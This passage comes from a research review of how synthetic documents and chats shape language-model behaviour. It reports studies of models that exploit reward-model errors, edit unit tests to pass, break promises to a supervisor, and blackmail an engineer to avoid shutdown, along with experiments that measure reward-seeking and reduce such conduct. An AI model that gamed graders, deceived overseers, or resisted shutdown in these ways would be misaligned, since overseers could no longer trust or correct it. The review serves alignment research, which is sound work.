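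The documents describe an invented Oxford study that found 52 errors in reward models. For example, reward models supposedly give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and prefer Python code with variable names like `totalSum`, although Python programmers normally write `total_sum`. According to the documents, users don't want any of this. Marks and colleagues trained the model on 522,670 such documents. On multiple-choice questions about their content, the average probability it assigned to the right answer rose from 42% to 90%.

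Next, the researchers trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors. To produce the training chats, they told the model to maximise its score and to plan each answer in a hidden scratchpad. They then deleted the instruction and the plan, so the chats showed Python code with the odd variable names but no reason for them. They also removed every chat to which one of the remaining five errors could have applied. To hold out an error about answers in Spanish, for instance, they would remove all answers in Spanish. That left 74,177 chats.

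The table shows how often the model exploited an error when it had the opportunity. The rates start above zero because some ordinary recipes contain chocolate.

| Stage | 47 rehearsed errors | 5 held-out errors |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After the chats | 33% | 34% |

The held-out errors appeared about as often as the rehearsed ones, with margins of error of 2 to 4 points. Both rates rose further during reinforcement learning, which rewarded only the 47 rehearsed errors. Two other ways of choosing the five held-out errors gave similar results.

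The model also picked up errors that were not in its training data. In one test, the prompt contained several news articles, including one about a newly discovered bias of reward models toward code blocks. When the user asked about a different article, on solar panels, the model put part of its answer in a needless code block. It did this less when the article described the biases of other groups, such as mathematicians, so it hadn't simply become more suggestible. Before the model was trained on the chats, this difference was close to zero.

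Three of the four auditing teams found the aim. All three had access to the training data and came across the synthetic documents there. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, did not find it.

Baines and colleagues got a weaker result with their charter for choosing ships' crews. Seven of its clauses can decide which crew gets a job, and they wrote chats demonstrating five of them. Models followed these five almost perfectly even without training on the charter documents. For the other two clauses, which appeared only in the documents, training on the documents raised the share of correct choices from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, but only from 26% to 37% in a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters.

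In their other setting, the documents describe Python 4, an invented version of the programming language in which every line ends with two semicolons and there is a third truth value, Perhaps. After training on chats containing programs that demonstrated four of its rules, models of three sizes used four other rules less than before.

Baines and colleagues call this surprising. A possible reason for the result is that the example programs contained places where an undemonstrated rule could have applied but didn't, which would teach the model to ignore that rule. Marks and colleagues had removed all such examples. The number of demonstrated behaviors may matter too. A model can easily learn five rules about crews or code one at a time, but a wish to please reward models explains 47 unrelated quirks much more simply than 47 separate habits would.

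### From conversations to agentic tests

Li and colleagues tested whether training on documents and single-exchange chats without tools can change what a model does with tools. They used scenarios like the office blackmail test, in which an email agent can avoid being replaced by leaking company data or putting an employee in danger. Their guidelines explain how fear of being shut down can distort a model's judgement and why it shouldn't assume that the end justifies the means. The guidelines also draw on Buddhist ideas about impermanence.

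| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68% | 54% |
| Chats with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then the same kind of chats | 5% | 7% |

These figures are the shares of runs in which the model took a harmful action. In both models, training on documents and then on chats *without* reasoning also led to fewer harmful actions than training only on chats with reasoning. This would be useful to developers who prefer not to train a model's reasoning directly, so that it remains a reliable sign of what the model is doing.

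The documents also reduced the number of chats the models needed. Qwen2.5 reached a similar rate with about 40 times fewer chats, and Qwen3 with 60 times fewer, or 10 times fewer if the chats included reasoning. This comparison doesn't count the 41 million tokens of documents.

Baines and colleagues confirmed the main result. They measured misalignment rates of 3.3% and 10.7% for the trained models that Li and colleagues had released, and 6% and 10.9% for models they trained themselves. But the benefit shrank when some chats contradicted the guidelines. When 2% of the chats did, the rate for Qwen2.5 rose from 6% to 31%, compared with 65% for a model trained without the documents. At 20%, the rate returned to the original model's 67%. For Qwen3, the benefit disappeared only at 80%. Li and colleagues had reported that the rate changed much less as the share of contradicting chats grew, but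 their curve starts at about 50% misalignment, while their main results give 5% for the same condition.

Anthropic uses a similar combination on its own products. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a test to avoid being shut down. They conclude that because the safety training consisted almost entirely of chats without tools, the model fell back in a scenario with tools on what it had learned about AI in pre-training, including from science fiction. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a different name.

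To change those expectations, the researchers generated articles, papers and podcast transcripts about Claude's constitution, and stories about AIs that live up to it, none of which were about blackmail. They trained a base model on these documents and then on a small, general set of chats. With their best large collection of documents, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

Stories accounted for part of this. In a separate comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Many stories describe an AI setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation, and narrate its thoughts. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether this emphasis on mental health matters or whether any stories about kind AIs would have the same effect.

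The improvement persisted through reinforcement learning in a smaller Claude model, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), documents about aligned AI made little difference on realistic chat and agentic tests.

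Anthropic has applied these methods to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on the blackmail test and related tests. It is unclear how much the documents contributed to this score, because Anthropic also improved the chats and made the reinforcement learning more varied. For example, it added descriptions of tools to existing harmlessness exercises. The tools were useless for the task, but models trained this way improved faster on the agentic tests.

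### Reasons, rules and rewritten answers

The content of the chats mattered a great deal. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of the model declining to misbehave in scenarios much like the tests. Its average rate of misbehavior over three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%.

They then gave the model extra instructions, such as to think about its role and respect established rules, had it write new answers, and removed the instructions before training. The model still declined every time, but it discussed its ethical obligations instead of just ignoring the temptation. Training on these answers reduced the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much data reduced it to about 1%.

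A very different set of chats did equally well with only 3 million tokens, 28 times fewer. In these chats, a *user* faces a dilemma and asks for advice. In one, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defences act on a larger share of the network without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold, suggests ways to speed up the approval process, and says the decision should involve others at the company. The model trained on these chats also did best on a broader assessment of misaligned behaviour, where training on scenarios close to the tests had helped less.

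However, the advice had to be good. In the last step of the pipeline, Claude rewrote each answer after comparing it with the relevant part of the constitution. Without this step, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of cases instead of about 1%.

Li and colleagues tested whether reasons also help in the guidelines. They wrote three versions of the guidelines with the same five rules. One contained only the rules, one also explained the values behind each rule, and one instead added many detailed subrules, matching the explanations in length. Both longer versions led to less misalignment than the rules alone.

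The explanations were better at preventing one failure, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify a harmful act. Training on the bare rules introduced this failure into 20% of Qwen2.5's responses. The rate was 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3, the corresponding rates were 6%, 2% and 0%. The researchers trained each version on both documents and chats, so the comparison doesn't show which produced the benefit.

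The most effective documents about Claude's constitution imitated ordinary web text or discussed the constitution openly, as a student might in a report. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that these documents explore the details instead of prescribing behaviour.

### Gemini learned to list its traits first

In a 2026 research update, Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team describes a similar attempt on Gemini 3 Flash. This attempt took longer to succeed. The team wrote a short document of desirable traits, generated web-style texts about a Gemini that has them, and then trained the model on chats in which users ask for difficult advice, as in the Claude study. A larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote the answers with the relevant trait in its prompt, and the team removed that prompt before training.

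All four behavioural tests differ from those single-exchange chats:

| Test | What the model faces | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Delusion validation | It plays a therapist, and a model playing the client pushes it to confirm increasingly severe delusions | No |
| Constraint violation (ODCV) | It is under strong pressure to perform and could do better by breaking a constraint | Yes |
| Agentic misalignment | It reads emails that threaten its goals or autonomy and could leak information | Yes |
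| Audit agents | Over five turns, another model tries to make it violate one trait, changing tactics as it goes | No |

Chat training improved results on all four tests, with gains ranging from mild to significant. The documents helped on most of the tests, often adding to the gains from chat training. General ability stayed about the same. The team reports most of these results only as plots.

To measure recall, the team asked the models abstract questions, such as "What are three important values?", and scored how well each point in the answer matched the traits document. Training on the documents raised these scores much more than chat training alone did. The early models trained on documents could list the traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation.

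Kutasov and colleagues found a closer link between recall and behaviour. Among models trained on different collections of documents, those that recalled more of the constitution also gave better answers to open questions and blackmailed less. But the collections varied widely in size, and more documents could improve recall and behaviour separately. The correlation is also compatible with the Gemini result if models need less training to recall the constitution than to act on it.

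The team at Google DeepMind trained models on documents for many weeks without a positive result, and the training often severely damaged the model's abilities. The team suspects that one cause was starting from a model that had already gone through chat training, which is consistent with the experiments on training order. The damage also made the tests harder to interpret, because a model that has forgotten how to use tools can look like one that refuses to misuse them.

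Other problems came from patterns that looked harmless in any single example. Many early documents had a character who criticised Gemini and then realised that Gemini had been right, which may have sent a mixed message. One set of chats was meant to teach the model to ask for clarification of vague requests, but the model learned to ask all the time, even when the user wanted to know what 1+1 is. If nearly every example calls for a trait, the model can lower its loss by always showing the trait, without learning when it is appropriate.

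The team therefore had a language model search the data for overused patterns, but removing a pattern didn't always help. Many of the chats opened by validating the user's feelings, and the team thought this might lead the model to validate delusions. Filtering out these chats reduced such openings from 26% of answers to 20% but left the delusion score about the same.

The documents that finally worked came from a fuller description of the traits, including how to trade them off and when not to apply them. Before writing each text, the generating model had to plan which trait the text would show, what Gemini would do, and how to make the reason clear. The team didn't test these changes one at a time, so any of them might be unnecessary.

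### Does a model need both?

When Marks and colleagues left out the documents but kept the later training, the model exploited the held-out and newly introduced errors much less, so training on 47 errors alone was not enough to teach the general habit.

The evidence that the documents need the chats is weaker. The documents alone barely changed the model's behaviour when each began with a document tag, but they made the model exploit the errors more when Marks and colleagues trained without the tag. The tag may have tied the information to documents, making the chats more necessary. Reinforcement learning could also teach the general habit without supervised chats, which mainly ensured that the model tried exploiting errors often enough for the rewards to take effect.

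In the agentic tests by Li and colleagues, training on documents and then chats generally worked much better than training on either alone. The exception was Qwen3, which came close to zero misalignment without any documents when trained on up to 80,000 chats that included reasoning. The advice chats had a similar effect on Claude. Both sets of chats included reasons as well as behavior, so they may have provided the explanation that would otherwise come from the documents.

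Documents can also contain demonstrations. The blackmail rate of 19% came from a model whose later chats were mostly about everyday tasks such as mathematics and coding, but many of the stories it was trained on show an AI behaving well. To test how much such examples matter, Baines and colleagues took the two charter clauses that the chats did not demonstrate and replaced documents showing them in use with general descriptions of the same length. The benefit of the documents shrank in both models. Models therefore seem to benefit from both explanations and demonstrations, but either can come from documents or chats, so the original account is too simple.

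The format still makes some difference. Kutasov and colleagues turned each document into a chat in which a user asks a question and the assistant replies with the document's content. Models trained on the original documents recalled the constitution better and made up less about it than models trained on the chats, but the gap was smaller on open-ended questions. The researchers suggest that a model is used to learning facts from documents, and that chats about unfamiliar facts may teach it that the assistant makes things up. The loss mask on the user's messages could also contribute, as it did for Slocum and colleagues.

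A model trained on both the documents and the chats may still not fully believe that the documents describe it. After training on the constitution documents, Claude models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. This difference remained when the later chats included carefully written answers in line with the constitution, and Kutasov and colleagues still found it in Claude Opus 4.5.

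## Documents about what graders reward, and how models then act

Most documents about a model's values describe how an AI behaves, so a model can follow them by imitating the description. Documents can also describe only what somebody else wants, without saying how the model responds. Marks and colleagues taught Claude which errors reward models make, but they also trained it on chats that exploited those errors. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, left out such chats and used documents to find out whose wishes a model already follows.

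A **grader** is the automated process that scores a model's answers during reinforcement learning. Developers want the model to learn the task, but it may instead learn to work out what the grader rewards and aim for that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this **reward-seeking** in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because it shows only when what the grader rewards conflicts with what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), their shorter account for OpenAI's blog, gives an example. A user asks a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata in the prompt describes a grader that rewards even ones, and the model answers 4.

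The simplest test is to state such conflicts in the prompt, but the results depend on small details of wording. When the researchers put the conflict in the user's message, GPT-5.5 favoured the grader by 19 and 40 percentage points in two comparisons. After they added one line hinting at a hidden task, the figures were −9 and −5. A capable model may recognise an open conflict as a test and respond as the tester seems to want. The researchers therefore implanted the preferences through SDF, so that the prompt contained only an ordinary task.

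### Why it takes two copies

Most of the experiments use choices of Python style that don't affect whether a program works. For example, a program can build a list of the names that start with A using a list comprehension, `[n for n in names if n.startswith("A")]`, or a for loop that adds each matching name to the list.

If a model writes more comprehensions after reading that the grader rewards them, it may be aiming for a higher grade. It may also have inferred that users like comprehensions too, or the documents may simply have made comprehensions more salient.

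The researchers encountered the problem of inference, which they call **belief transfer**, in preliminary experiments. They trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that an invented EU regulation favors comprehensions. The model reasoned that leadership cares about complying with EU law, and switched to comprehensions. Models trained to please other parties changed their behavior about as much, whichever party the documents described, so the researchers couldn't use the test to tell the models apart.

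Their solution is **contrastive SDF**. Each model reads documents about two parties with opposite preferences, so it can't please both. The researchers also train two copies of the model, with the preferences swapped:

| | The grader prefers | Users prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Copy A | Comprehensions | For-loops |
| Copy B | For-loops | Comprehensions |

Both copies read about both styles and both parties, so a general liking for comprehensions raises the rate in both copies and largely cancels out in the difference:

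gap = R(G_f, D_¬f) − R(G_¬f, D_f)

R is the share of a copy's programs that have feature f (here, comprehensions). G is the grader, D is the opposing party (here, users), and ¬f is the alternative to f (here, for-loops). If copy A uses comprehensions in 80% of its programs and copy B in 50%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. If copy B uses them more often, the gap is negative, in users' favour.

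A gap in percentage points has little room to grow when both rates are close to 0% or 100%. For the main results, the researchers therefore use log-odds:

Δ = logit R(G_f, D_¬f) − logit R(G_¬f, D_f), with logit R = log(R / (1 − R))

Rates of 80% and 50% give a Δ of 1.39. Rates of 99% and 96% give almost the same Δ, 1.42, even though they are only 3 points apart.

The researchers wrote 24 universe contexts, one for each combination of four parties, three style choices and the two possible preferences in each choice. The parties are an OpenAI grader, people who use language models for coding, OpenAI's leadership, and EU law, which they included as a control because a model has little reason to think of it while coding. The other two style choices are between single and double quotation marks, and between catching errors and letting the program fail.

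Each context produced about 4,600 documents totaling 10 million tokens, so each copy trained on about 20 million. One document, a screencast script, claims that solutions with comprehensions pass 96% of the grader's quality checks. In another, a company meeting transcript, a speaker quotes OpenAI's chief executive calling double quotes "a commitment". The researchers tried to keep the documents free of any description of AI models acting on these preferences, because a model could simply copy the described behavior.

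To check that the gap identifies the right party, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version favoured the party it was trained to please. The version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points when users were the opposing party. But on three other coding tests, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers think they trained it too weakly, since the original model already leaned toward the grader. Its training still moved the gap toward users on all four tests.

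Changes in the gap are therefore better evidence than its size. If the documents about the grader happen to be more convincing than those about users, that inflates the gap, but it should do so about equally before and after a round of training.

### Four checkpoints of o3

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints of o3, copies of the model saved at different points in training. The checkpoints came from a reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers trained 36 models from each checkpoint, two for each combination of six pairs of parties and three choices of style. They gave these models 14 coding tests. Ten of the tests set the coding in a scenario with an ethical conflict, such as filing a safety report for an airline whose planes exceed the legal limits, but the researchers scored only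 the style of the code.

The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over all tests and styles, grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whichever party opposed the grader. The gaps between the other parties changed much less, so reinforcement learning did not simply make the model more responsive to anyone's preferences. The trend was clear on short Python tasks but not on every test. For example, on coding tasks that included a moral dilemma, the gap between the grader and users more likely shrank than grew.

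The researchers then used the same method to test whether a model keeps a promise, which matters more than its style. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other learned that the grader rewards honesty and that the leadership demands finishing the task by any means. In the test, the model needs special access to finish a coding task, and can get it only by promising a supervisor never to use a certain editing tool. It then can't finish the task without using that tool. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise.

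| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint already broke promises about as often before it read any of the documents, so they did not teach it to do so. Once it learned that the grader rewards honesty, it usually kept its promise, even though the same set of documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. The early checkpoint broke promises much less often after reading either set of documents than before, perhaps because they all made honesty more salient.

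In one run the researchers picked as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled from the documents that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader runs unit tests, which would fail if the model stayed honest. It made the promise and used the tool anyway.

The documents described situations much like this test. But the gap was also large for the late checkpoint and small for the early one in a second test, where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports. These results all come from a single reinforcement learning run, so they don't show how common the trend is.

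### Models trained to cheat

If the gap measures reward-seeking, it should be larger in models that have learned to cheat for reward. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 by reinforcement learning on coding tasks, rewarding them only for passing the unit tests. Both learned to change the test files instead of solving the task. Højmark and colleagues trained these models and the original versions on the same documents about coding style. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, for comprehensions on short Python tasks.

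| Model | Original | After training that rewarded cheating |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 15 |

The 86 means that swapping the grader's preference with the other party's changed the share of programs with comprehensions by 86 percentage points, averaged over the three opposing parties. These figures are not rates of cheating. The documents never mention editing tests, so the models seem to have learned a more general tendency to do what graders want. Redwood's researchers also had the impression that gpt-oss-120b took up the training more strongly than Kimi, which fits the sizes of the two changes.

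Training on the documents did not eliminate the cheating. One task included a test that contradicts another test, so no honest program can pass both. After SDF, the gpt-oss-120b model that had learned to cheat still passed the impossible test in 39% of runs, compared with 16% for the original model after the same SDF.

On most of the other coding tests, the models that had learned to cheat also had larger gaps than the originals. The main exception was Kimi on the test with the promise, where some gaps were smaller or negative. Kimi almost never wrote code to catch errors on that test, whatever it had read, and estimates of log-odds are very uncertain when a rate is close to zero.

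### Recall stayed level while behaviour changed

Better learning of the documents by later checkpoints does not seem to explain why the gap grew for o3. When the researchers asked directly which party preferred comprehensions or for-loops, all four checkpoints almost always recalled the grader's preference. They also recalled the other party's preference at high rates, with no steady rise over training.

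Good recall also doesn't determine which preference the original gpt-oss-120b follows. The model stated EU law's preference correctly 97% of the time and the grader's 95% of the time, but the code it wrote favoured the grader's preference.

In some models, the influence seems to run the other way, with the model's goal affecting what it recalls. The version of gpt-oss-120b trained to please OpenAI's leadership was also trained on documents saying that EU law prefers comprehensions and leadership prefers for-loops. It almost always recalled leadership's preference, but gave the right answer about EU law only 27% of the time. The researchers repeated the questions and sorted the answers about EU law. In 18% of them, the model recalled both preferences, considered what leadership would want it to say, and answered with leadership's preference. In another 33%, it swapped the two parties' preferences.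 Each of the three versions trained to please a particular party was best at recalling that party's preferences.

When the researchers retrained the same model on only the documents about EU law, it answered correctly every time. They conclude that the model trained on both sets of documents had also learned the fact, and that its tendency to please leadership kept it from answering correctly. The retraining shows that the EU law documents can teach the fact, but not that the model trained on both sets had learned it properly. That model could have swapped some answers because it confused two similar sets of documents.

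After training on a single set of documents, the gpt-oss-120b model that had learned to cheat gave no usable answer in 24% of its responses to the recall questions. It tried to look the answer up instead, for example in a code repository that didn't exist.

Later o3 checkpoints mentioned the implanted preferences more often in their reasoning, even when the reasoning was equally long, while their recall of the preferences changed less. On the ten tests with ethical conflicts, the earliest checkpoint mentioned them in about 1% of its longest responses, and the latest in 11%. On the four other tests, almost all mentions were about the grader.

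Højmark and colleagues accept that this explains part of the growing gap. To test whether it explains all of the growth, they kept only responses whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly, and the average gap still grew. But on each of the ten tests, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the earliest checkpoint's responses, and on several it kept none. The gap therefore doesn't clearly distinguish a model that gives the grader's wishes more weight from one that thinks of the grader more often. Either change makes the model's behaviour depend more on the grader, but the two may call for different remedies.

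The trend was much the same when the researchers compared responses of equal length, used percentages instead of log-odds, or included garbled responses. They also repeated one training run five times on a smaller model, and the final rate of comprehensions was between 82% and 86% each time. The five runs shared more than four fifths of their documents, so fully independent runs would probably vary more.

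In the test that states the conflict in the prompt, by contrast, o3's gap did not consistently grow from the early to the late checkpoint. The researchers suggest this is because the late checkpoint reasons more about whether it is being tested and follows instructions less well in general. They trust the SDF result more, but partly because they already expected reward-seeking to grow, so the disagreement is still a reason for caution.

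They also haven't tested whether the late checkpoint simply connects code with graders more readily than with users or executives because it is better at programming. They propose a test in which what the grader wants conflicts with Python's official style guide, which is at least as closely tied to coding.

### When a fact does not come to mind

Apollo's researchers had to change the standard recipe to get results like these. In early experiments, the models answered direct questions about the documents correctly but often ignored the facts during a coding task. This is the opposite of the salience problem in the cake experiments, where models brought up an implanted fact too readily. Slocum and colleagues added the document tag and the web text to prevent that, but both make Apollo's problem worse.

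The Apollo team therefore removed the tag, and in some experiments, including those on graders, they also removed the web text. This brings back the original problem and may make it easier for the model to identify the fact as implanted. Leaving out ordinary text can also make a model forget more of what it knew.

Højmark and colleagues searched about 80,000 responses for signs that the models suspected their new knowledge was fake. They used language models to narrow the responses down, read the most likely cases, and found one. In it, a model that had learned to cheat wrote that what it knew about the grader "may be a red herring", but it still tried to please the grader later in the response. The search could only find doubts that a model put into words.

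Another remedy is to write documents that are closer to the task. Suppose the test asks the model to rewrite part of a program in TypeScript. The model may not recall a document saying that EU regulators prefer code that catches errors, but one saying that EU rules require such code *when rewriting TypeScript services* gives it a more direct association. In some experiments, this greatly improved recall during the task. However, each kind of task requires new documents, and success on that task is weaker evidence that the model would use the fact elsewhere.

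The most effective remedy was to put the actual prompts from the test in front of the training documents. The model then learns to continue a task prompt with text about the implanted fact. The same documents can be reused with different prompts, so no new ones have to be written. But this also teaches the model to respond to a request with a web page or report. Some models became much worse as assistants, and the team largely stopped using this method.

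The researchers also compared one, three, five and seven passes over the same documents. They kept the total at about 20.5 million tokens, so more passes meant fewer different documents. In several experiments, three passes gave the best recall and the largest change in behaviour on the tasks. The loss of variety matters most when a model has to reason from a fact. The study of graders used a single pass.

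Finally, they tried to strengthen the effect when the model generates text instead of during training:

logits = logits_SDF + α · (logits_SDF − logits_base)

Logits are the scores a model gives to each possible next token. The formula takes the change that SDF made to these scores, multiplies it by α, and adds it again. This changed behaviour, but not much more than a little extra training would, and it requires running two models at once.

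Even without the tag and web text, models often don't use what they have learned. In the test with the promise, only about 1% of Kimi K2.5's responses mentioned what it had read about catching errors. Højmark and colleagues say a small gap in a new model would be hard to interpret, because the model may not be reward-seeking or the documents may not have worked. They also doubt that the method will keep working on models that can recognise when someone has changed their beliefs.

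### Documents about Claude's own reward hacking

Contrastive SDF comes after all other training, so no later training can weaken what the model learned from the documents. Hu and colleagues tested what happens when training continues after the documents. They wrote two sets of documents about an AI they called Claude, one in which Claude often engages in reward hacking and one in which it never does and always follows the user's intent. These documents describe the model itself, so the model could change its behaviour by acting like the Claude it had read about, even without examples to copy.

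The researchers trained several pre-trained models on one set or the other for three passes. The set in which Claude cheats had 149.9 million tokens, and the other had 92.3 million. This imbalance probably mattered little, since most of the change happened within the first 59 million tokens. The researchers then gave the models tasks that tempt them to cheat, such as writing a persuasive review of a phone from its specifications, where exaggerating would count as reward hacking. The prompt included a few examples of well-behaved responses.

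| Model | Before the documents | Claude cheats | Claude never cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model in an internal series | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Claude Haiku (base model) | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

The results were less consistent in the smaller models. The documents about cheating did not increase reward hacking in one of them. The documents about good behaviour did not reduce it in the smallest model, perhaps because 10–15% of that model's responses were off-task anyway.

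The models could write private notes before answering. In the largest model, the share of notes with reasoning about how to maximise reward rose from 0.5% to 7.3% after training on the documents about cheating. It also rose to 2.2% after training on the documents about good behaviour, even though the model cheated less. Some of those documents argued that following the user's intent is the best way to earn reward, so the model may have learned to think about reward along with a reason to behave well. Contrastive SDF is designed to detect when a model's behaviour depends in this way on what the grader rewards.

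Hu and colleagues then trained the Haiku models further with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of an answer, to measure the documents' full effect. They compared this with two more realistic kinds of training, supervised training on chats and reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers.

| Later training | Effect of documents in which Claude cheats | Effect of documents in which it never cheats |
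|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on format only | More reward hacking and deception | Less reward hacking, no change in deception |
| Supervised chat training | Slightly more reward hacking | No change in reward hacking |
| Reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless answers | Slightly more reward hacking | Less reward hacking |

Some of the slight increases may be due to chance. Realistic training almost entirely removed the most harmful effects. After training on format only, the model given documents about cheating tried to replace the function that tested its Python code in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the model given no documents. After either kind of realistic training, the rate was zero or indistinguishable from zero. Nearly all of the increase in deception disappeared too, except in one version of the reinforcement learning, where the model's notes were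 not hidden from the process that scored it. In that version, the rate of deceptive reasoning was 1.5%, compared with 0.1% without the documents.

The researchers also tested whether the models adapt their political answers to the user's stated views. The documents no longer had a significant effect on this behavior after supervised training on Anthropic's production mix of chats. After the other kinds of training, at least one of the two sets of documents still had one.

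Overall, the documents' effects lasted better through reinforcement learning than through supervised training. Hu and colleagues suggest that this is because supervised training replaces the model's answers with ones from elsewhere, while reinforcement learning selects among answers the model already gives. They tested each kind of training separately. Real assistants usually go through both, so they expect less of the effect would remain. The models trained on documents also wrote correct Python programs less often, and during reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless answers, they never scored as high as the models trained without documents.

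Documents can affect how a model responds to later training, even when their effect is barely visible after chat training. In a further experiment, researchers trained models on the documents and then on chats that taught them only to be helpful. The models then showed very little reasoning about reward. Next, the researchers trained them in a simple reinforcement learning environment that encouraged cheating. All of the models learned to cheat more, but those trained on documents about Claude's reward hacking reasoned about reward much more often than the others.

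## Facts that are recalled but do not change behaviour

Hu and colleagues found that realistic later training removed most of the effect their documents had on how Claude models behaved. In March 2026, OpenAI published a related experiment that used a more capable reasoning model and a wider range of tests. It concerns **self-fulfilling misalignment**, the idea that a model trained on stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or escape control comes to expect AI to behave this way, and then does so itself. If this is right, documents about well-behaved AI should have the opposite effect.

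### A test on a model like o4-mini

The researchers started with a pre-trained model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, in which AIs choose a responsible action over a harmful one. They trained a second copy on the same amount of text in which AIs choose the harmful action, and left a third copy out of this stage. The documents came from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) and include research papers, news articles and film plots. In a film pitch from the first set, an AI that checks another AI's code decides to be honest about what it finds. A news feature from the second set describes an AI monitor that keeps quiet about a security flaw.

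All three copies then went through the same post-training, with supervised training and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. OpenAI left out safety training because it could have hidden or strengthened the effect of the documents. The three models ended up about equally good at science questions and programming.

| Tests | What the model faces | Difference between the models |
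|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Dilemmas like those in the documents, with one good and one bad action | Clear, in the expected order |
| Chat (seven tests) | Realistic or difficult conversations, including real ChatGPT traffic likely to elicit deception | Little between the two sets of documents on five tests |
| Agentic | Chances to break rules secretly, underperform on purpose or cheat on impossible coding tasks | None on average |

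The two exceptions among the chat tests favoured different models. The model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs did better in a blackmail scenario, while the model trained on documents about misbehaving AIs did better on a test about difficult tradeoffs in areas such as health and law. Both did at least as well on every chat test as the model trained on neither set. The researchers suggest that any documents about AI safety may make the subject more salient, regardless of how the AIs in them behave.

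OpenAI trained only one model in each condition, so some of these differences may be due to chance. None of the tests measures whether the models could recall what the documents contained. The multiple-choice questions come closest, because they use the dilemmas that the documents describe. The experiment shows that the effect shrinks as the tests become less similar to the training text, but it is only an inference that the models still remembered the documents when they ignored them.

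### Why the earlier study found more

Tice and colleagues had reported a much larger effect with the same kind of documents. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and tested them on two-choice questions. In one question, an AI has to design its successor and can either make it loyal to the developers' goals or make it loyal to the AI's own values and hide this from evaluators. A model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. When about 1% of the training text was documents about well-behaved AIs, the rate was 9%.

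The benefit also lasted through post-training. With a system prompt asking the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rate was 34% without the documents and 9% with them.

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | Similar to o4-mini |
| Documents about good AIs | 5.5 billion tokens, or 500 million in late-stage versions | 340 million tokens |
| Ordinary text in the same stage | Yes | No |
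| Post-training | Chats and preference training, with some safety examples | Supervised training and reinforcement learning, without safety examples |
| Tests | Multiple choice | Multiple choice, chat and agentic |

The choice of tests probably explains much of the gap. Both teams used the multiple-choice questions and found the expected order on them. Tice and colleagues had no chat or agentic results to compare with OpenAI's, because their models were too weak for realistic tasks with tools.

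Their documents were also very close to their main test. They wrote about 2,800 documents for each of 2,671 questions, and every document was about an AI behaving well in a similar situation. This similarity can't fully explain the result, because misaligned choices also fell from 40% to 6% on another 1,503 questions for which they wrote no documents. But those questions also have two options and cover the same kinds of risk, so they are much closer to the documents than a coding task is.

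OpenAI's model also had less room to improve, because all three versions scored much higher on the multiple-choice questions than the models in the earlier study. Guessing between two options gives 50%, so the small model's original 45% may partly reflect uncertainty about what an AI would do, and documents that answer this question can help a lot. The scores that OpenAI's post gives for the earlier models differ from those in the February 2026 version of *Alignment Pretraining*, so the absolute numbers are hard to compare.

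The smaller number of tokens is a weaker explanation for OpenAI's result. Tice and colleagues added only 500 million tokens of documents at the very end of one base model's training. After post-training, this model chose misaligned actions 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for one trained on ten times as many of these tokens. Still, a larger model may need more text, and OpenAI lists the small amount as a possible reason.

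Documents may change behaviour less after reinforcement learning than after supervised training. Baines and colleagues compared the two in their experiment on ships' crews, using a Gemma model that didn't write out its reasoning. After supervised training on example answers, the charter documents raised the share of choices that followed the charter by 34 percentage points over a control. After reinforcement learning on the same task, they raised it by only 8 points. The task rewarded choices consistent with both the charter and profit, so this is only indirect evidence about training on mathematics and code.

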